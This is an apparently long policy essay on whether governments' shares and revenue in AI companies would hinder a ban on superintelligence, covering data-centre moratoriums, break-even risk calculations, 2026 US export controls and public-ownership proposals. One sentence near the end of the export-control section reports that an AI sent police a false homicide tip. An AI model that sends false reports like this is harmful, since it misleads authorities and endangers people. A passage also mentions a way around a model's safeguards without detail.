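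Opponents reply that tax exemptions for data centres cost more than the property taxes bring in. Even if they are right, Loudoun may gain, because Virginia bears most of the cost of its sales-tax exemption while the county collects the property tax. A ban that saved Virginia money could therefore ruin Loudoun's budget.

Loudoun has tightened its rules without stopping construction. In March 2025 its supervisors ended "by-right" development, which had let companies build data centres on suitably zoned land without the supervisors' approval. Neighbouring Prince William County began moving in the same direction in September 2026 (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*). Loudoun can now refuse a new project while keeping the income from existing ones, and Prince William will soon be able to do the same.

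Places with less data-centre revenue to lose have gone further. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025. By the following August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Urbano counted eight new local moratoriums in one week of September 2026. That same week, Woodford County became the first in Kentucky to ban data centres permanently. Woodford, a small county known for its horse farms, collects far less data-centre revenue than Loudoun.

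New York took the largest step on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium, which blocks new large data centres for up to a year (ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026)). The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium (Hughes (2026), *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

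Hochul's order may eventually bring in more money, though. In her announcement, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, she also proposed repealing sales-tax exemptions for massive data centres and helping local governments obtain millions of dollars from new ones. A government can use a pause to demand better terms, but a permanent ban would leave it with nothing to charge for.

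Aton describes most of the local moratoriums as pauses while officials write standards. Some may last longer than planned. Baltimore County, for example, extended its moratorium by a year in September (Bansil 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). In Washington state, Governor Bob Ferguson backed stricter regulation in December but stopped short of the moratorium that environmental justice groups wanted (Sundberg 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

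Merino (2026), in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*, counted measures in eight states to ban or restrict data centers. Ballot measures let residents bypass officials who want the revenue, although residents also benefit from the services that revenue funds.

None of this shows much public support for banning superintelligence. Hochul said she was protecting the environment, the electricity grid and people who pay power bills. A county that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and traffic, even if the company builds it in the next county. But a country that was the only one to ban superintelligence would still face the danger from superintelligence built elsewhere.

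### When bans passed and when they lasted

| | Revenue at stake | Substitute | Harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US alcohol** | About a third of federal revenue before the First World War | Income tax, until the Depression | Visible in families and saloons | In force 1920, repealed 1933 |
| **New Zealand smoking** | NZ$1.5 billion over four years | None agreed | Well documented, but delayed by decades | Passed 2022, repealed 2024 before the main measures took effect |
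| **UK smoking** | Part of £6.5 billion a year in cigarette duty, lost gradually | Little needed at first | Same as New Zealand | Passed 2026, applies from January 2027 |
| **Danish oil licences** | About 13 billion kroner in total | Little needed | Climate change, mostly felt elsewhere | In force since 2020 |
| **US data centres** | $1.3 billion a year in Loudoun, far less in most counties | Existing data centres keep paying | Immediate and local | Mostly pauses, with a few permanent bans |

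In every American and European case, legislators could afford the ban on the day they passed it. Congress could rely on the income tax, while Britain, Denmark and most of the counties kept their existing income and gave up only income from later sales or new projects. The amount of income mattered less. Britain collects far more from tobacco than New Zealand did, but its law reduces that revenue more slowly.

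Both repeals came when a government suddenly needed money. The American government had lost most of its income tax revenue, and New Zealand's new finance minister had lost the tax that was meant to pay for her party's tax cuts. In both countries, other people already wanted repeal for different reasons. The need for revenue helped them win, though in New Zealand they might well have won without it.

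Support across parties seems to protect a ban better than a high legal barrier does. Britain's two largest parties both proposed a smoking ban. New Zealand passed one over the opposition of parties that soon took power and repealed it. Prohibition in the United States lasted less than 14 years, even though it was in the Constitution and repeal needed the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

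Visible harm helped campaigners against data centres, but it explains little about the other cases. New Zealanders and Britons knew equally well that smoking kills, and Denmark acted on a harm that mostly falls on other countries. A government may not need victims at home to pass a ban that costs it little money.

These cases make bans look easier than they are, because in each one legislators or officials at least adopted a ban. Many governments that depend on oil revenue have never seriously considered ending oil production.

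### Income that does not exist yet

Superintelligence earns nothing today, so a ban would remove only income that governments expect. It should therefore be easier to pass than Prohibition was, because no finance minister would have to replace a third of the budget. No one has a habit of using superintelligence either, so a ban would not face millions of defiant customers, as Prohibition did.

New Zealand shows the limits of this advantage. Its restrictions on tobacco shops and nicotine had not yet reduced sales when the coalition repealed them. But the Treasury had already lowered its revenue forecasts to account for the law, and repeal would let it raise them again. Expected income begins to affect politics once officials include it in a forecast. If finance ministries start to count on faster growth from superintelligence, a ban would leave a shortfall in their plans even if no one had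 built superintelligence yet.

AI shares also differ from Denmark's stake in its oil licences. The shares' price already includes some of the future income, whereas little of the licences' value depended on undiscovered fields.

Tobacco duty in Britain and New Zealand was already falling before either country passed a ban. Danish oil production and gas income from Groningen were falling too, so the longer these governments waited, the less they had to give up. Under a superintelligence ban, the income forgone would instead grow. The ban would also probably have to last through several recessions, and Prohibition did not survive its first deep one.

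## Whether the stake is large enough to decide the matter

The critics' third premise is that a government's stake in AI could block a ban that would otherwise pass. That depends on how large the stake is compared with everything else the government would consider, and for the United States it is very small.

### A break-even calculation

A government gains from a ban on superintelligence if

Δp × L > S + R + C

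Here Δp is how much the ban reduces the probability of a catastrophe, and L is the loss the catastrophe would cause. The ban would lower the value of the government's shares by S, reduce its revenue by R, and impose a strategic cost C, which is what the country would lose to its rivals by stopping. Dividing S + R + C by L gives the smallest reduction in risk that would make the ban worthwhile.

By Phillips' figure for 6 November, the government's Intel shares were worth $24 billion, about 0.3% of annual federal spending of roughly $7 trillion. Suppose a catastrophe would cost one year of American GDP, about $30 trillion, and a ban would make the Intel shares worthless. If the shares were its only loss, the government would still gain from a ban that cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250.

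A higher share price barely changes the result. In July the Intel stake was worth $42 billion, or 0.6% of annual federal spending, which puts the break-even point at 0.14 points. Washington might also acquire 5% of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed such a stake with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts its value at $42.6 billion. Losing both the OpenAI stake and the Intel shares at their November price would raise the break-even point to 0.22 points.

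A year's GDP is also a low estimate of the damage, because campaigners fear human extinction. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. For 340 million Americans that comes to more than $4,000 trillion, which lowers the break-even point to about 1 in 180,000. Economists designed the $13 million figure for small risks to individuals, so applying it to a whole population is questionable. But it would have to be hundreds of times too high before $24 billion mattered much.

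Lost revenue could matter more than the shares. If Nvidia had kept selling chips to China at the rate of its best recent quarter, the 25% tariff would have raised at most $2.4 billion a year. If that income lasted forever, it would be worth $24 billion at a 10% discount rate, as much as the Intel stake. A ban that took $2 trillion off the value of American AI companies would cost the Treasury much more, about $530 billion in future corporate tax, unless other companies made up some of the lost profit. The break-even point for the corporate tax alone is 1.8 points.

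The strategic loss could be greater than any of these. If officials believe that a defeat by China would also cost a year's GDP, and that stopping alone would raise the chance of it by one percentage point, the expected loss is $300 billion, more than 12 times the value of the Intel shares. Stopping alone would also reduce the benefit of the ban, since a Chinese lab might build superintelligence anyway.

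### The same sum for the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates' economy produces roughly $600 billion a year, about a fiftieth as much as America's. If MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investor, owns $30 billion of Anthropic shares, as estimated earlier, and a ban halves their value, MGX loses $15 billion.

| What the government loses | Amount | One year's GDP | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: half the Intel stake | $12 billion | $30,000 billion | 0.04 points |
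| US: the whole Intel stake | $24 billion | $30,000 billion | 0.08 points |
| UAE: half of MGX's estimated Anthropic stake | $15 billion | $600 billion | 2.5 points |
| UAE: half of a $100 billion AI portfolio | $50 billion | $600 billion | 8.3 points |

A government that took the danger seriously could still accept 2.5 points, but one that thought superintelligence was probably safe would not. The table leaves out wealth held abroad. Abu Dhabi's state funds own well over $1 trillion in assets, and a global catastrophe would destroy much of their value too. Adding $1 trillion to the possible loss reduces the 2.5 points to about 0.9.

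However, the Emirates would not lose the $15 billion by signing a treaty, because Anthropic's shares would fall when Washington banned superintelligence, whatever Abu Dhabi did. The shares give Abu Dhabi a reason to lobby against an American ban, but little reason to stay out of a treaty that the United States and China have already signed. By then, Abu Dhabi would mainly stand to lose the value of its data centres at home. If signing reduced that value by $9 billion, it would have to cut the risk by 1.5 points to be worthwhile. It might well do so, because one holdout with enough chips could defeat the ban.

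### How a small stake could still matter

Nobody can measure Δp, so officials have to estimate it. If they think a ban would cut the risk by one percentage point, the ban is worth $300 billion to the United States and the Intel shares are irrelevant. If they think the cut would be 0.05 points, the ban is worth $15 billion, and the possible loss on Intel would outweigh it. Even a financial interest too small to change this calculation could influence the estimate of Δp, because people find it easier to doubt a danger when acting on it would cost them money. This may have happened to the Dutch officials who doubted the danger at Groningen.

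A stake can also change what officials pay attention to. They can see Intel's share price move every trading day, but they have no daily figure for the chance of losing control of AI. A politician might ignore anything that happens after the next election. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years and a president counts only the first two, the break-even point for the Intel stake rises from 0.08 to 0.4 points.

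Government ownership can also give a company better access to officials. Governments talk to the managers of companies they partly own, and those managers usually know more about AI than the officials do. Officials who hear mostly from the industry may come to share its view of the risk.

However, companies can influence what officials believe, what they pay attention to and whom they meet, even when the government owns none of their shares. Trump had lunch at the White House with about 20 executives and investors on 29 September 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat on his right and Elon Musk on his left, and the government owned shares in neither man's company. The executives would keep their access if Washington sold its Intel stake.

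The theory is also hard to disprove. If a government rejects a ban, critics can blame the stake, and if it passes one, they can say the government overcame the stake's influence. A fairer test would give the same evidence about AI risk to officials who manage the government's shares and to similar officials who don't, then compare their estimates of the risk. Without results from such a test, the indirect effect of a small stake is plausible but unproven.

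### Does any state gain from superintelligence?

Some advocates of a ban reply that governments would want one whatever stakes they held in AI. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by RUSI, a London defence think tank. He says no state has an interest in anyone developing an uncontrollable technology that could deprive every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should be able to agree on a ban, at least in principle. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition.

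If Browne is right about control, a government's AI shares don't matter, because they would be worthless after a catastrophe. But his conclusion depends on governments sharing that belief. Suppose a government expects to gain as much from a superintelligence it controls as it would lose from one it can't control. Building one then looks worthwhile if the chance of control is above 50%. If the gain would be three times the loss, the chance only has to be above 25%. The required chance is lower still if a rival will probably build superintelligence anyway, since stopping would not avoid the danger.

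Browne contrasts AI with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. He says today's leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance. Their warnings may persuade some governments, but nobody has a calculation that could settle the matter for the rest.

Even governments that agree with Browne might fail to stop, because each prefers to stop if the others do but will keep going if it expects them to cheat. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Inspections could solve the problem, because no government wants to cheat if it knows the others have stopped. But if governments believe they could control superintelligence, each may prefer to build it even when the others stop. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would then need penalties large enough to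 outweigh what a government expects to gain by building it.

### Would a narrow ban spare existing business?

ControlAI instead proposes banning superintelligence and leaving most of the AI industry in business. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", which include computing power and today's AI systems. They want every country to ban superintelligence, even if it has to act alone. But they oppose a US-only ban on new data centres, because the precursors are valuable to the country's economy and armed forces.

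This would protect much of what governments own, at least at first. But Leahy and Alfour also want an international agreement to regulate and monitor the precursors. They suggest export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain level, and sanctions, tariffs or trade embargoes on countries that automate too much of their economies. Such limits could reduce the growth that chipmakers and AI companies expect from ordinary products.

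If Leahy and Alfour are right about algorithms, the limits would probably get tighter. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that saving comes from better chips. Leahy and Alfour warn that as algorithms improve, existing data centres might eventually be able to run superintelligence. Regulators would then have to supervise those data centres more closely, so a ban that spared current business at first might not continue to spare it.

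How much a narrow ban would cost shareholders depends on how much of the share price rests on expectations of superintelligence, which can't be determined from the price alone. Anthropic was worth nearly $1.8 trillion after its November listing. An investor paying 25 times annual profit would need to expect profits of about $72 billion a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024 without superintelligence, so investors could value Anthropic this highly because they expect it to become a business like Google.

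Some people inside the company expect far more. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees envision 17% economic growth in 2030, a rate at which the economy would double in about four and a half years. It is hard to see how that could happen without something close to superintelligence, but employees' hopes don't show what investors have paid for.

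For the United States, it hardly matters how much of Intel's share price depends on superintelligence. If the share is 10%, a narrow ban would cost the government $2.4 billion, and the break-even point is 0.008 points of risk. If it is 90%, the figures are $21.6 billion and 0.07 points. For MGX's estimated stake in Anthropic, the break-even point rises from 0.5 to 4.5 points over the same range, measured against Emirati GDP alone. The narrow-ban reply is therefore most reassuring to governments whose stakes are largest relative to their economies.

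### What Washington did in 2026

The US government restricted two leading labs in June 2026, though it owned shares in neither. It began with a voluntary scheme on 2 June, when Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners.

Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware describes this as the first use of American export controls on an AI model instead of hardware. The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials appeared to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company warned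 that applying this standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases.

The restrictions did not last. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a limited group use Mythos 5 again after considering "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, his department lifted the controls on both models. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls.

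OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026). Officials wanted time to look for threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse. OpenAI accepted the delay but said it should not become the long-term default, and the administration approved a broad release on 9 July. At the time, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described the administration as rethinking its hands-off approach.

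Offering the government a stake may also have helped OpenAI win approval for its release, though nothing shows that it did. Altman said that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had both taken part in the approval, according to Quartz (2026). He had reportedly raised the idea of a government stake in OpenAI with the same two men, and he confirmed that the talks were continuing as the model went on sale. But government experts had tested the model, and Anthropic got its own controls lifted nine days earlier without any known offer of shares.

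By the autumn, Washington had returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board committees to examine the results. Trump called the promises "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that breaks its word.

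The White House kept some of its authority. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the administration said that reporting such incidents was "not optional". Even so, VandeHei and Allen describe the federal government as largely hands-off.

The June restrictions show that the government can impose heavy costs on a leading lab at a few hours' notice, despite its promises to the industry. But it restricted the use of finished models and did not stop either company from training more powerful ones. It acted because of concerns about hackers and foreign governments, not superintelligence. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, so they are little evidence of whether Washington could keep a ban for decades.

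### Would rivalry be enough without a stake?

Competition with China may be another explanation for American resistance to a ban. On 29 September, Trump described AI as a race with China in which there would be no second place. He and Xi had agreed a week earlier to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but even about that he said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Politicians prefer to give patriotic reasons for their decisions, so Trump's words alone cannot rule out a financial motive. He also spoke of the "unbelievable growth" that AI would bring. But he has boasted about the government's profit on Intel, so he evidently feels no need to hide an interest in the shares.

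The government's Intel stake lost about 60% of its value between June and November. If the stake were driving policy, the administration's resistance to regulation should have weakened as there was less to protect. Instead, the administration stayed opposed to new rules for American labs and tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips, as we would expect if rivalry with China were driving policy. This is only weak evidence, because even at its peak the stake was tiny compared with the federal budget.

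Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, yet they call a data-centre ban in the United States alone "unilateral disarmament". If people who campaign for a ban can oppose a one-sided restriction because of China, a government that owns no shares in AI companies could easily do the same.

Rivalry is therefore enough to explain why the United States would refuse to stop alone. It explains less about how the United States would respond to a treaty that reliably bound China. Stopping would then be a much smaller strategic sacrifice, though the country in the lead would still have more to give up. If the United States kept refusing, or demanded exemptions for companies it partly owned, the case that money was the reason would be stronger. Neither government has offered such a treaty, so this has not been tested.

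Rivalry is a weaker explanation in the Emirates, because they have little chance of beating either country to superintelligence. Money is probably a bigger reason for any resistance there.

The two motives can also reinforce each other. Evidence that China was secretly breaking a treaty would probably be ambiguous, perhaps a missing shipment of chips or an unexplained building. An official who would benefit from ending the ban might find such evidence more convincing than one who would not.

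## Whether public ownership would make a ban easier

The critics treat a government's AI shares as an obstacle to a ban. Some supporters of public ownership argue instead that a state which owned enough of the frontier labs could make them slow down or stop. Two American proposals from 2026 would give the public a share in the labs, but only one would clearly bring control over the labs.

### OpenAI's fund and its offer of shares

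In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas that included a Public Wealth Fund, in which every citizen would have a stake. According to the main passage, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in both AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from. The passage does not give the fund any say in what the labs build.

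OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas, which it calls "intentionally early and exploratory", as a response to the move "toward superintelligence". The gains that citizens would share are therefore ones that a ban might prevent.

OpenAI's offer of shares is more concrete. Sam Altman first suggested the idea to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute 5% to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*).

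Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The offer was still a proposal in November 2026, when *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compared ways for the government to own parts of AI companies.

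One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favour with the administration. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that the labs may be seeking insurance against regulation and other dangers. If he is right, OpenAI would be giving up 5% of its shares partly to make measures like a ban less likely.

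Anthropic has not made a similar offer. A source said in July that the company and the administration had not discussed a government stake, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. Senator Sanders's bill names Anthropic as a supporter of an AI sovereign wealth fund, which overstates the company's position. In *Economic policy responses*, Anthropic listed such funds among ideas for a future with dramatic job losses, but warned that the proposals were not necessarily its own policy.

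Anthropic's more recent suggestions rely on individual accounts and taxes. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting existing capital accounts, which are now limited to index funds, hold other assets. Amodei has said governments might need to tax AI companies to pay for a universal basic income (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026)). Anthropic also accepts that governments may have to control the speed of AI's rollout if the economy cannot adapt, but *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) discusses doing this through regulation.

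### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026. It would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, and they would pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of each company. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion, reducing a 10% investor's stake to 5%. The bill requires shares of every class, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. A company that paid too little would owe enough extra shares to raise the Treasury's stake to 60%.

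The tax would apply to data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as to developers of large models. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates what the fund would be worth at current valuations in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

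The president would choose a seven-person commission from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint as many directors as the fund's shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue those goals at the expense of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care.

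Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will expire when that Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but Trump could veto it.

### What votes and board seats would add

A government can ban superintelligence without owning a share of any AI lab, but passing a law is slow, and a single legislative chamber or a president can usually stop it. A commission with half the shareholder votes in a lab could act much faster. It could block any proposal that needed a majority, and would probably win most votes because some private investors do not vote. Sanders says the public "must have the ability to slow it down", and his office expects the commission to block decisions that harm Americans.

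Shareholders do not normally decide which models a company trains. They elect directors, who supervise the managers. Sanders's bill deals with this by giving the state seats on the board and freeing its directors from the usual duty to protect the company's finances.

Directors also have access to more information than most regulators. They can ask about the next training run, the chip budget and the results of internal safety tests before any law requires the lab to report them. After a ban, a lab that wanted to run a secret superintelligence project would have to hide it from some of its own directors. The US government's stake in Intel does not give it this kind of access.

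A state that owned half of every lab could also slow them all together, so no lab would have to stop alone. The state would gain little from one lab beating another, whereas an investor in a single lab may oppose a slowdown because a competitor could overtake that lab.

But the bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates, or "has the effect of coordinating", their competitive conduct. Voting to end superintelligence research at several labs at once would probably break that rule. The commission could argue that each vote was a separate safety decision, but the rule covers the effect as well as the intention. If the commission stopped the research at only one lab, the others could hire that lab's researchers and continue.

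The revenue threshold would also keep a company out of the fund if it tried to build superintelligence before selling anything, even though a ban is meant to prevent that work. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence.

A halt imposed through shares would also be easier to reverse than a law. If the commission decided by majority, four commissioners could end the halt, while repealing a law would take a vote of Congress. The bill protects commissioners from dismissal without cause, but their terms last only five years, and a ban might have to last for decades. A commission vote could stop a lab while Congress debated a ban, but it would give other countries little assurance that the halt would last.

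### Compensation for a shutdown

Another argument for public ownership is that the state would have fewer private owners to compensate if it shut the labs down. How much this would save depends on whether the state would owe those owners anything.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The rule applies most clearly when the government takes something for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking.

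A rule that only restricts what owners may do with their property is much less likely to count as a taking. *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) concerned a brewery that was worth $10,000 for making beer and no more than $2,500 for anything else. Kansas banned alcohol, and the Court ruled that the state owed the brewer nothing because it was preventing a use it considered harmful.

Courts now usually decide whether the government owes compensation by considering how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court made an exception for rules that remove all the economic value of land, which normally require compensation. But the Court added that owners of other property should expect that new rules might make it worthless. A law that banned superintelligence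 but let labs keep their chips and current products would therefore probably not require compensation. If the government confiscated the chips, it would probably have to pay for them.

Ownership would save the public little even if courts ordered compensation for a ban. In the hypothetical $1,000 billion company, a ban costs the owners $500 billion. A state with half the shares would pay the private owners $250 billion and lose $250 billion on its own holding, for a total of $500 billion. It would pay the same amount in compensation if it owned no shares. The state would save money only if it had acquired its shares for less than they were worth.

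Sanders's bill would give the fund its shares without compensating existing shareholders, so a Fifth Amendment challenge is a greater danger to the fund than to a ban. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, but shareholders could argue that demanding half of a company is a seizure rather than a tax. They could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. If a court ordered full compensation, the government would owe about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year.

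### What the state would lose as an owner

A ban that halved the value of Sanders's fund would cost it $3.5 trillion. By the earlier break-even calculation, the ban would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 12 percentage points to justify that loss, compared with 0.08 points to justify losing the whole Intel stake. Private investors would bear the loss if the fund didn't exist, but the fund would make the government's own budget depend on whether it imposed the ban.

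Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would still receive less each year. A 5 per cent annual payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. If the fund halved in value, a family of four would receive about $2,000 less a year.

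The payments would also put pressure on the companies to make money. The bill says the payments must not require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from company dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, about seven times what Alphabet earned in 2024. A commissioner who wanted to halt a profitable lab for safety reasons would face a Congress that expected the lab's dividends.

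A much smaller stake could also affect official decisions. Axios argued that owning part of OpenAI would give the government a "vested interest" when it decided whether to limit the release of the company's models. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute doubts that it could remain neutral if it also owned them (reported by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that officials would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed.

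Other opponents expect the state to be too strict. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* predicts that government directors would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Supporters of a ban might welcome the slowdown. These fears concern different parts of ownership. The Forum objects to officials sitting on company boards, while Kimball also worries about what the state would lose if a company failed.

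Supporters expect public ownership to change the behavior of citizens as well as officials. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. People who owned part of a lab might become more attentive both to the risks it took and to their yearly payment.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly all its residents since 1982 and is the best available test of whether such payments create voters who defend an industry. Scott Goldsmith, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage who studied the programme for many years, describes how the dividend gave residents a personal interest in protecting the state's oil fund. Governor Jay Hammond had wanted this because he feared that politicians would spend the fund.

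Alaskans did defend their payments. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, and two years later he dropped his re-election campaign. The winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised larger dividends. But voters have not always got their way. According to Sanders's bill, the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022, when it included a one-off energy payment, to $1,000 in 2025.

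There is less evidence that the dividend made Alaskans defend oil companies. Voters narrowly kept a cut in oil taxes in 2014 and rejected an increase in 2020. But higher oil taxes could have helped fund larger dividends, so people who cared only about their payment had a reason to vote against the companies. Alaskans also depend on oil for jobs and public services, and they pay no state income tax. They would have reasons to protect the industry even without a dividend, as Norwegians do.

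The fund's investments also make the dividend less dependent on the oil industry. Alaska puts its oil money into shares, bonds and property around the world. If oil production stopped, the fund would receive no new royalties, but it would keep its investments and could continue to pay dividends.

Sanders's fund would begin with only AI shares, so its payments would depend directly on the companies that a ban would restrict. Its recipients would probably resist a ban more strongly than Alaska's experience suggests. OpenAI originally proposed a fund with varied investments, which is closer to Alaska's. If a ban halved the value of AI companies and they made up 30% of such a fund, a $1,000 payment would fall to about $850, compared with $500 if the fund held only AI shares.

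### Shares for rival governments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence while investors from around the world buy their shares. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

A company's home country would keep its legal power over the company. The United States, for example, could halt development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. Sanders's 50% tax would break such a promise.

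Bostrom hopes that rivals who shared in the profits would be less willing to take part in a dangerous race. He also thinks shared ownership would be fairer than American nationalisation, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population from owning a share. He accepts that people in poor countries would have little influence, but argues that most realistic alternatives would give them even less.

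Bostrom's model is designed for building advanced AI, and its effect on a ban is uncertain. If China owned 20% of the leading American lab, it might worry less about that lab's success and be more willing to negotiate. But in this hypothetical case, a ban would cost China $100 billion. America's promises to investors could also help them claim compensation, because they could argue that the government had encouraged them to rely on their property rights. Bostrom also suggests spreading data centres across several countries to make seizure harder, which would make it harder for any one government to enforce a ban.

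### Four designs compared

Wu asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The table applies this distinction to a ban, using the same hypothetical company, which would lose half its $1,000 billion value.

| The state's rights | Example | State's loss as a shareholder | Power to stop the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cash flow only** | OpenAI's public wealth fund and probably its 5% offer. Intel is close to this | $25 billion with 5%, $50 billion with 10% | Little or none |
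| **Control only** | A golden share with no claim on profit | None | A veto over specified decisions |
| **Both** | The Sanders bill | $250 billion | Half the votes, plus board seats |
| **Neither** | Regulation or a ban by law | None | Whatever the law provides |

Bostrom's model combines several of these designs. Foreign governments could receive profits and have votes, while the home government could own nothing and rely on its laws. Amodei's tax would give the state no shares, but people who received a basic income from the tax would have the same reason to oppose a ban as people who received dividends.

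Cash-flow rights alone are the least useful to a government that might want a ban, because they give it something to lose but no additional power. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* predicts that Altman's talks with Trump will produce this kind of arrangement, through non-voting shares or private contracts to share revenue. The size of the stake would limit the harm. If a ban halved OpenAI's value, a 5% holding would lose about $21 billion, less than the government's Intel shares lost between June and November.

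Sanders's design gives the state far more power, but also more to lose. His bill would suit a ban better if Congress let the commission coordinate safety decisions across labs and diversified the fund's investments. Diversifying them would take time, because selling trillions of dollars of AI shares quickly would depress their price.

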